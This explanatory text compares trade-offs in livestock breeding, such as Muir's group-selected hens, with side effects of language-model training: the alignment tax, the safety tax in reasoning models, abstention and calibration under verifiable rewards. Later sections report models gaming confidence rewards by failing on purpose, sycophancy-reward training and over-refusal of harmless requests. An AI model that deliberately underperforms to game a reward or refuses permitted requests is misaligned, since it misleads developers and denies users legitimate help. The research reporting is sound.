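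### A simulated loss outside the index

An index can also leave an unscored trait worse off. In *Genetic correlations*, a summary of their simulations, Cuyabano and colleagues supposed that a hidden trait, such as how an animal divides its resources, governs the trade-off between milk and fertility. They added a fourth trait to represent something that breeders don't yet record but might want later. It had a correlation of 0.8 with the hidden trait and almost none with milk or fertility, so breeders would have had no sign in their usual records that it was at risk.

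The simulation covered 50 generations of breeding under each of three scores and was repeated 500 times. The first score counted only milk, the second gave 80% of the weight to milk and 20% to fertility, and the third moved some of fertility's weight to the hidden trait. Under the second score, milk and fertility both improved, but the hidden trait did worse than under either of the other scores, including milk alone.

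This result is limited because the summary ranks the three scores without showing whether the unrecorded trait fell below its starting level. The ranking is also puzzling. The hidden trait did better under the second score than under milk alone, so the unrecorded trait, which is closely tied to it, should have done better too. Cuyabano and colleagues give no explanation. The simulation shows that a loss of this kind is possible under one set of assumptions, but it doesn't show how likely the loss is in real cows.

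Breeders can't measure the hidden trait directly. Cuyabano, Motta and colleagues (2024), in *Selection for antagonistic traits must balance diversity in terms of genetic correlation*, suggest favouring bulls whose daughters show a less negative correlation between milk and fertility. A version that moved half of fertility's weight to the hidden trait this way kept 78% of the gain in fertility.

### Muir's hens

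Sometimes a score measures the right trait but credits it to the wrong animal. Hens that share a cage compete for food and may peck one another, sometimes fatally, which is why farmers trim their beaks. A hen can therefore lay more eggs partly by making her neighbours lay fewer. Suppose that in a cage of ten, one hen lays 20 extra eggs a year by bullying the others, and each of the other nine lays five fewer. A breeder who scores hens individually will breed from her, even though the cage as a whole lays 25 fewer eggs a year.

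More generally, let $d_i$ be hen i's inherited effect on her own output and $s_i$ her inherited effect on the output of each cage-mate. In a cage of n hens, her contribution to the total is

$$d_i + (n-1)\,s_i.$$

Selection on single birds acts mainly on the first term, while selection on whole cages acts on the sum and so can favour a hen that lays slightly less but leaves the others alone.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, tested selection on whole cages in an experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorns, a breed of laying hen. Muir housed the daughters of each sire together in one cage and kept or rejected each family as a group. Because relatives share genes, grouping them this way makes the inherited differences between cages larger. Averages for cages of ten unrelated hens would have a tenth of the genetic variance found among single birds,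 while averages for cages of ten half-sisters would have about a third.

The table compares the selected line's annual results in the second and sixth generations.

| Measure | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Hens survived about twice as many days, while their daily rate of laying rose by about 30%. Egg weight did not change. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, which surprised Muir. The rate of laying was still rising at the end of the experiment.

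Muir also kept an unselected line of about the same size in single-bird cages, where hens could not attack one another. In the sixth generation, 9.1% of these hens died, almost the same rate as in the selected line's shared cages. Muir concluded that trimming the selected hens' beaks would not reduce deaths further.

The unselected hens lived alone, so the comparison doesn't show how many of them would have died in shared cages in the same year. Better care could therefore explain some of the fall from 68%, though probably not most of it, given its size. The published results also include no line selected on individual birds' output in the same cages, so they don't measure how much worse the usual method would have done.

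Sceptics object that Muir chose crowded cages to bring this effect out. Cows and wheat don't live in such conditions, and their yields keep rising even though breeders usually ignore the effects of one individual on another. That is a good reason not to expect group selection to produce a similar gain in every species. The rising yields suggest that breeders can often ignore these effects without losing much production, but they don't show that the effects are harmless to traits outside the score.

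Laying hens are a practically important exception because many commercial flocks live in groups. Some breeders now measure hens in more than one kind of housing. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* lists laying performance and mortality in both single and group cages, and feathering quality in group cages. It reports genetic gains in the second and third laying periods of 0.389 and 0.497 in single cages, but only 0.215 and 0.199 in group cages.

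## The alignment tax: abilities lost when models are trained on human preferences

When language models were trained on human preferences, the score rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and the models lost some of their ability in tasks such as reading and translation. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. In the breeding cases, by contrast, the score mostly measured production, and the losses were in health or fertility.

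Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described the worry that making a model helpful, honest and harmless might also make it less capable. Their main test involved no reward. Before each question, they put a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, small models did worse with the prompt, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) did better. On Lambada, a test of word prediction, models of all sizes did slightly worse with the prompt, though changes in formatting had a much larger effect. A prompt can confuse a model but can't erase what it has learned, because it doesn't change the weights. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive methods might reduce abilities more.

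### InstructGPT and the pretraining mix

OpenAI saw this loss of ability when it used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that people preferred the final model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. But RLHF by itself had lowered the scores on several public tests. The table gives results for the largest model, with a few worked examples before each question. Higher scores are better.

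| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and simple arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Some qualities improved. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 75% with RLHF alone. The people ranking the answers had instructions to reward humility about what one knows, so truthfulness was partly in the score. (RLHF can still make calibration worse.)

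Ouyang and colleagues reduced the losses by continuing to train on the kind of text GPT-3 had originally learned from. Each update combined a step toward higher reward with a step toward predicting this text better, so the quantity to maximize became

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence} + \gamma \times \text{average log-probability of pretraining text}.$$

The InstructGPT researchers set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.02 and γ, the weight of the pretraining loss, to 27.8. They used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote. This doubled the training time but hardly changed how much people liked the answers. It recovered all of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of it on DROP and translation.

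Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well. On a smaller model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2, 100 times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, but the two reading scores still did not fully recover. This is probably because the penalty compares the models only on answers to the training prompts, which were mostly customers' requests for things like stories and ideas. It therefore does little to directly protect skills that those prompts rarely require, whereas pretraining text covers a much wider range.

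Even with the mix, when Ouyang and colleagues trained the smaller model for twice as long, its scores on both reading tests started above GPT-3's and gradually fell to slightly below them.

Some of the measured loss was probably a change in how the model answered. These reading tests compare the words of an answer with a short reference answer, so a correct but wordy reply scores badly. A version of GPT-3 that had only imitated human-written answers scored 15.8 on DROP without worked examples, compared with 27.5 for the original. With worked examples it scored 35.9, slightly above the original's 35.3, so it still had the ability. RLHF alone left a gap of 7.5 points even with the examples, so a change of format is unlikely to explain the whole loss.

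### Averaging the weights from before and after

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, looked for a remedy that did not need the pretraining data, which many developers don't release. Their main experiment used a self-training loop on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the language model was trained on the chosen answers. Over the rounds, the reward rose while reading and translation steadily declined. Common sense improved at first, then declined too.

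They then compared ways of limiting the damage, including stopping early and penalizing changes to the weights. All of them preserved some ability at the expense of some reward. The best overall was also one of the simplest, averaging the weights of the model from before and after preference training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

If a weight was 0.50 before training and 0.70 after, and α is 0.5, the averaged model uses 0.60. Averaging requires no further training, so a developer can try many values of α with little compute.

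Lin and colleagues found that averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the other methods, including a KL penalty, which they tested in separate reinforcement learning runs. Mixing in pretraining data did better than averaging on reading but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much pretraining text as preference data. The added text was still well under 1% of the model's original training text, so it may have included too little material for some skills.

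Averaging the model's weights from before and after training only in the layers nearest the input, and leaving the other layers as they were after training, raised both the reward and the ability scores. Lin and colleagues argue that these layers handle basic features, such as word meanings, that both kinds of task need. The two versions of the model rely on partly different features, and combining those features makes failure less likely than relying on either set alone.

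They therefore refined the method, choosing a separate α for each of three blocks of layers, and applied it to two larger models that other developers had already trained on preferences. The win rate is how often GPT-4 judged the model's answers better than those of a reference model.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
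| The same, averaged | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| The same, averaged | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

The gains are small, and Lin and colleagues say the tax has not disappeared. But every score rose, including the one for preference, so preference training had not brought these models to the point where improving one quality required reducing another.

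### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can lose much more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had trained to reason, and trained it further on 1,000 examples of safe responses to harmful requests, using one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, the working is always a single sentence declining to answer, followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the working is long and considers the particular request. In the table, reasoning accuracy is the average over three mathematics and science tests, and the last column gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

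| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

In this pipeline, each stage of training worsened the quality it left out. Training for reasoning more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated them but left the model worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. The side effects of training can therefore reduce ability as well as safety.

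Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But the model in this experiment imitated fixed examples, and no scorer rated its own answers. Imitation tends to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning does, and Huang and colleagues accept that their result may not carry over. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning approach that is meant to improve safety without reducing general ability. It starts with a supervised warm-up, then trains the model with several automatically checked rewards.

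Huang and colleagues also found that training on SafeChain lowered another model's score on a science test by only one point. That model came from the same DeepSeek family as the model that wrote SafeChain's text, and they suspected that examples do less damage when they resemble what the model being trained would write itself. However, SafeChain also did little for that model's safety.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the model. They had it restate the DirectRefusal examples in its own words, discarded rambling restatements and those containing comments on the task, and trained it on the rest. They also tried both the original and restated examples with low-rank training, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small add-on that can change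 the model in only a limited number of directions.

| Training of s1.1-7B | Reasoning accuracy | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| Original examples, all weights | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| Reworded examples, all weights | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| Original examples, low-rank | 58.0% | 38.3% |
| Reworded examples, low-rank | 59.2% | 98.7% |

Rewording recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy but slightly reduced safety. In the low-rank version, there was no alignment tax. In a separate test with 600 examples, accuracy was 29.0% when none were reworded and 66.4% when all were.

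Rewording helped less with two other safety datasets, where it recovered 21 and 3 points and left accuracy about 14 to 16 points below the starting model's. Low-rank training on the original examples did nothing for safety, which is odd because *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that low-rank training on plain refusals made models as safe as full training did, with reasoning close to the original level. The two experiments used different training settings, which might explain the disagreement, but in both, a model became much safer with little loss of reasoning.

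### Forgetting or a real conflict

A model can lose an ability through forgetting, in which training disrupts weights the ability depends on, even though another way of reaching the same score would have left them intact. It can also lose an ability because the goals conflict, meaning that no model of that size can reach the score and keep the ability. To tell the two apart, researchers can change the training method while holding the score roughly constant, and see whether the ability survives.

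By this test, most of the loss in these experiments was forgetting. Xie and colleagues' model had 18.5% reasoning accuracy after the most damaging method and 59.2% after the least damaging, but its safety score was almost the same after both. InstructGPT recovered most of its lost ability while remaining about as popular. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, SafeChain lowered a third model's science score by eight points without making it safer. Extra safety can't explain that loss, though the science test has only 198 questions.

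An early loss is weaker evidence of a trade-off here than it was in Lenski's bacteria. Unlike random mutation, training changes all the weights at once, so it can disrupt an unrelated skill almost immediately. Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal run, for example, took about ten minutes.

Two methods try to prevent this disruption. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats much of the tax as interference similar to forgetting. Before applying each safety update, the method removes the part of the update that lies along directions in the weights associated with general ability. By the earlier formula for a small training step, this makes the predicted change in those abilities close to zero. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) looks at attention heads, the components that let a model relate one part of a text to another. Training the heads where safety and usefulness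 conflicted most caused severe losses. Training the same number of parameters in low-conflict heads made the model equally safe with much less damage.

Comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models, and the three safest were all reasoning models, so safety and reasoning ability can coexist. But the ranking doesn't show whether those models would have reasoned better without safety training.

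"Forgetting" may also be too strong a word for some of these losses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes knowledge overwritten by training from knowledge that is still present but harder to trigger, and places the alignment tax in the second group. That fits the DROP scores that recovered with worked examples, and it may also fit the safety tax. Xie and colleagues found that their trained models kept repeating stock refusals, which they say explains why the models' answers to mathematics problems differed so much from the original model's. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from problems the models declined to attempt.

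Surveys disagree about whether the tax is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as inevitable and notes that a slight loss remained after the remedies it reviewed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a trade-off. The second position fits the newer results better. A remaining loss doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, since researchers may not have found a gentler method yet.

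Refusal of harmless requests is the clearest candidate for a real conflict. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, training on ten DirectRefusal examples raised a model's safety score from 38% to 89%, but the model then answered only 52% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 100%. Part of this drop is due to a fault in the training data. After training on ten examples from another dataset, all of harmful requests, the model answered 44% of the harmless ones. After training on the full dataset, which also taught it to judge whether a request was harmful, it answered 81%. Better examples may raise that figure further, but a model that has only the text of a request must treat a pharmacist and a poisoner the same way if both ask about a lethal dose in the same words.

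## Right-or-wrong rewards: effects on abstention and calibration

Training on human preferences can weaken some of a model's abilities. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) targets ability directly, but it may worsen abstention and calibration instead.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average if it answers, and 0 if it says it doesn't know. Guessing therefore has a higher average score than abstaining whenever p is above zero, even at one in a thousand. This is why abstention fell in every round of the earlier worked example.

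To make abstaining worthwhile, the scorer has to rate a wrong answer below no answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe a scheme by Kalai and colleagues in which a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Trying then earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

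which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75 the penalty is 3, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%.

A right-or-wrong reward also ignores confidence, so any change in calibration has to come as a side effect.

Pretraining, by contrast, rewards a kind of calibration. The model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. On average, that penalty is smallest when the probabilities match the real frequencies. OpenAI's GPT-4 is the best-known model to have lost some of this calibration later. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its expected calibration error (ECE) on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training. Because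 the post-training relied on human preferences, this result shows that a model can lose calibration after pretraining, but it doesn't test the effect of right-or-wrong rewards.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how a right-or-wrong reward affects abstention. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and then gave them unanswerable questions. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the solver must identify it from the average of the rest. The problem doesn't say that the list starts at 1, so it has no single solution. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed that the list held 18 numbers and answered 37.

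Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The table compares ordinary training with a version in which unanswerable problems replaced 10% of the training data. On those problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward. The figures for unanswerable questions are abstention rates.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems: ordinary → mixed | Unanswerable factual questions: ordinary → mixed | Accuracy on AMC23: ordinary → mixed |
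|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.15 → 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

Ordinary training reduced abstention to nearly zero almost everywhere, but it had been low to begin with. Before training, all four models had abstention rates of 20% or less, averaged over the three tests of unanswerable questions. On the unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 30% to 8%. Only the exact phrase "I don't know" counted as abstaining, so a model that explained in other words why a problem had no solution got no credit.

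The ordinary training set included no deliberately unanswerable questions, so training on solvable problems probably reduced abstention by changing the weights that all prompts share.

Mixing in unanswerable problems reversed the loss in three of the four models. Accuracy mostly fell by 5 points or less. It fell by up to 10 points on AMC23, but that test has only 40 problems, so 10 points is four problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely learned to abstain on mathematics when unanswerable problems made up 10% of the mix. At 30%, its average abstention rate reached about 0.9, with little loss of accuracy. At 50%, accuracy fell in most of the models, by about 10 points in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama.

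Some of that loss may come from faulty data. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable problems by altering real ones. Shi and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that about 13% were not properly unanswerable. Training on the faulty ones would reward a model for giving up on problems it could solve.

Because the added training problems were all mathematical, Shi and colleagues take the results on factual questions as a sign that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. That is possible, but a model that replied "I don't know" to every question outside mathematics would also have scored a perfect 1.00 on the factual test, which contained only unanswerable questions. The five accuracy tests would not have detected this behavior, since they were all mathematical.

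*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions across 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Training for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. But models can learn to reason by imitation as well as from rewards, so this average doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

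### Rewards for abstaining

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training on factual questions that have answers. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's results on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Imitating correct answers | 40.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
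| 1 for correct, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 1 for correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention in both models. Llama learned enough to give fewer wrong answers than before, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave more. Qwen's abstention rate fell from 32.5% of questions to zero, while its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0% and its correct answers from 23.0% to 37.0%. Training the models to imitate correct answers also eliminated abstention. Any training set in which every example ends with an answer may teach a model to always give one.

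Penalizing wrong answers had the opposite effect. Qwen abstained on 83% of the questions and got only 11.9% right. Gao and colleagues trace this to the way Group Relative Policy Optimization compares answers within a group. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If seven of eight replies are wrong and one is an abstention, the average score is −0.875, so the abstention scores well above average and is strongly reinforced. Abstentions then become common before the model has had a chance to find correct answers.

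KARL, the method Gao and colleagues propose, rewards abstention only when every answer in the group is wrong. If even one is right, abstaining earns the same penalty as a mistake. Early in training, part of the data uses the plain right-or-wrong reward so that the model explores first. With KARL, Llama answered 42.7% of questions correctly, up from 34.9% with the fixed penalty, but made somewhat more errors. The right-or-wrong reward still produced more correct answers, at 56.3%. Some of the extra correct answers under that reward were presumably lucky guesses, which a developer who wants a cautious model may be happy to lose.

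Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that a reward that ranks outcomes correctly can still produce a poor policy. They trained a small network to navigate mazes. Reaching the goal earned 1, stopping at an easily reached safe square earned 0.4, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. Every maze was solvable, so the best policy was to reach the goal every time. But with two standard algorithms, the network soon went to the safe square 100% of the time. This happened at every tested safe-square reward of 0.3 or more. At 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square almost entirely.

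Once every attempt ends on the safe square, all attempts earn the same score and the algorithm has no difference to learn from, just as a breeder can't select on a gene variant that every animal carries. Arora and colleagues therefore changed the quantity to maximize to

$$(1-c)\,\log P(\text{success}) + c\,\log\bigl(1 - P(\text{error})\bigr),$$

where c, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the model should be. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a policy that almost never succeeds still gets a strong push back toward success.

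The method also worked on language models. On problems from AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% compared with the setting that rewarded success alone, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 points. The success-only model could have been right on at most 20.9% of the problems, so the cautious one was right on at most 17.8% and must have abstained on at least 73%.

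### Abstention and calibration can change separately

The Qwen models that no longer tended to abstain come from a larger set of comparisons by Tu and colleagues, which also covers calibration. "Unattempted" counts the questions on which a model gave no usable answer. Accuracy and ECE cover only the questions that the compared models attempted. The question sets differ between model families, so the counts are comparable only within a family.

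| Model | Unattempted | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary version | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary version | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
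| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement learning) | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Abstention collapsed in all three families, but the change in calibration varied. Calibration worsened in the 14B family and improved greatly from DeepSeek-V3 to R1. In the 32B family, the reinforcement learning model had almost the same ECE as the ordinary version.

Part of R1's improvement in calibration comes from higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, V3's average confidence was about 77% and R1's about 66%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by about 18 points, 7 from higher accuracy and 11 from lower confidence. R1's training also included imitation stages, so this comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the whole change.

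A single figure for "reliability" would hide these differences. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions at 90% confidence, gets 36 right and abstains on the rest. After training, it also answers the other 60 at 20% confidence and gets 12 of them right. Its ECE is zero both before and after training, but its wrong answers rise from 4 to 52. Another model might keep abstaining on the same 60 questions but raise its confidence on the other 40 from 90% to 100%. It would still give 4 wrong answers, but its ECE would rise from zero to 10 points.

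A loss of abstention is easier to repair if the model stays calibrated. Users of the first model could restore the earlier abstentions by ignoring every answer below 50% confidence, if they can see its confidence. Tu and colleagues' ECE figures can't show whether this would work for the 32B models, because the figures exclude the roughly 2,400 questions that only the reasoning models attempted.

Calibration can also withstand a reward that seems designed to damage it. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt and −1 for contradicting it, plus a bonus for confident wording. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.097 to 0.103. Despite the paper's title, this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

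The test was weak, though. Before training, the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo thinks it resisted the training. Sahoo also measured confidence by the probabilities the model gave to options A to D, but the bonus depended on its wording. A model could learn to sound certain without changing those probabilities much. The result is stronger evidence that 750 training steps were too few to damage this model's calibration than it is that such rewards are safe.

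### Rewarding truthful confidence

A penalty for wrong answers sets in advance a single confidence threshold above which answering is worthwhile. Another fix is to have the model state its confidence and include the accuracy of that statement in the score, much as dairy breeders add fertility to a selection index. This can be done with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best average score when they state the probability they actually believe.

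Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome a (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Their method, RLCR, subtracts it from the usual reward:

$$\text{reward} = a - (q - a)^2.$$

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

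The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to create real uncertainty. They tested the model on that task and on six unfamiliar ones, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

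| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, expected calibration error (ECE) fell on the trained task because more of the model's answers were right. It rose on unfamiliar tasks because accuracy hardly changed while confidence increased. Accuracy and ECE add up to 100% on the trained task and 99.9% on the unfamiliar ones, as they would if the model claimed near-total certainty about everything. On both kinds of task, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues had not asked this model to state any confidence during training, so the drift toward certainty was a side effect.

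RLCR nearly matched the right-or-wrong reward's accuracy on the trained task. On unfamiliar tasks, its expected calibration error was 0.21, half that of the right-or-wrong reward but still large. Training a second model to judge the first one's answers did almost as well, at 0.24, but requires running two models.

In a separate experiment on mathematics, RLCR produced an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the right-or-wrong reward. A version first trained to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell significantly. Damani and colleagues suspect that forgetting caused this drop. Forgetting is also the likely cause of much of the alignment tax.

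Developers can also use confidence scores to make a model abstain, by discarding answers that score below some threshold. Arora and colleagues compared this use of RLCR with their own method on mathematics, and their method gave more correct answers with fewer errors. RLCR has the advantage that each answer still comes with a confidence score, which different users can treat differently.

### Confidence rewards that models can game

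If the reward gives calibration too much weight relative to correctness, a model can earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. Under RLCR this earns 0, while an honest attempt with probability p of being correct earns p² on average, which is never less than 0. If the Brier penalty counted double, an honest attempt would earn p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model would do better on those questions by answering wrongly on purpose.

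Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to do this. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt with a 40% chance of success, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training, on medium-difficulty questions from two datasets. A wrong answer with confidence near zero earns about 0 under every reward listed, so a model earns more by failing on purpose when the average reward for an honest attempt is negative.

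| Reward | Honest attempt at 40% | Accuracy, altered HotpotQA | Accuracy, DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.40 | 42.5% | 39.4% |
| Correctness and Brier (as in RLCR) | 0.16 | 41.8% | 38.0% |
| Correctness and double Brier | −0.08 | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | −0.27 | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | −0.24 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The models did learn to fail, and some gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The relative loss was largest on the hardest of the altered HotpotQA questions, as the arithmetic predicts. These models would have looked good to a developer who measured only calibration.

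Models did not always exploit a reward that could be gamed. On BigMath, another mathematics dataset, the model trained with the double Brier penalty was about as accurate as the one trained on correctness alone. A milder logarithmic penalty, which in theory can be gamed only at confidence levels below about 0.5%, also caused no visible harm.

Tan and colleagues also worked out a general condition for a safe reward. Truthful confidence must earn the most at every level of p, and that reward must rise with p. Many formulas satisfy this condition. Some penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence and others do the reverse, and the trained models mostly leaned in the expected directions. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee good accuracy. One reward that meets it, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, left accuracy on medium DeepMath questions at 22.6%, compared with 39.4% for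 rewarding correctness alone.

### Guessing by current models

Benchmarks can reward guessing too. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that grading without a penalty for errors encourages both models and the companies training them to attempt every question. The main score on its test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, therefore penalizes wrong answers. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

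In late 2026 the rates for leading models differed widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers the November release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting. In the firm's October results, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

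GPT-6.2 Astra had a high rate even though it was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy. A model can also get a low rate without knowing much, since one that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0%. In an earlier set of results, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The rate also doesn't show how many questions a model gets right. A model that is right 60% of the time and has a rate of 59% gives wrong answers to about 24% of all questions. So does a model that is right 20% of the time and has a rate of 30%, although its rate makes it look about half as prone to guessing.

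Models can guess less often without losing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's guessing rate had dropped from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The rate was later 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra, but this may not mean that the progress reversed, because the test has changed over time. It had 6,000 questions at launch and has 3,000 in version 1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

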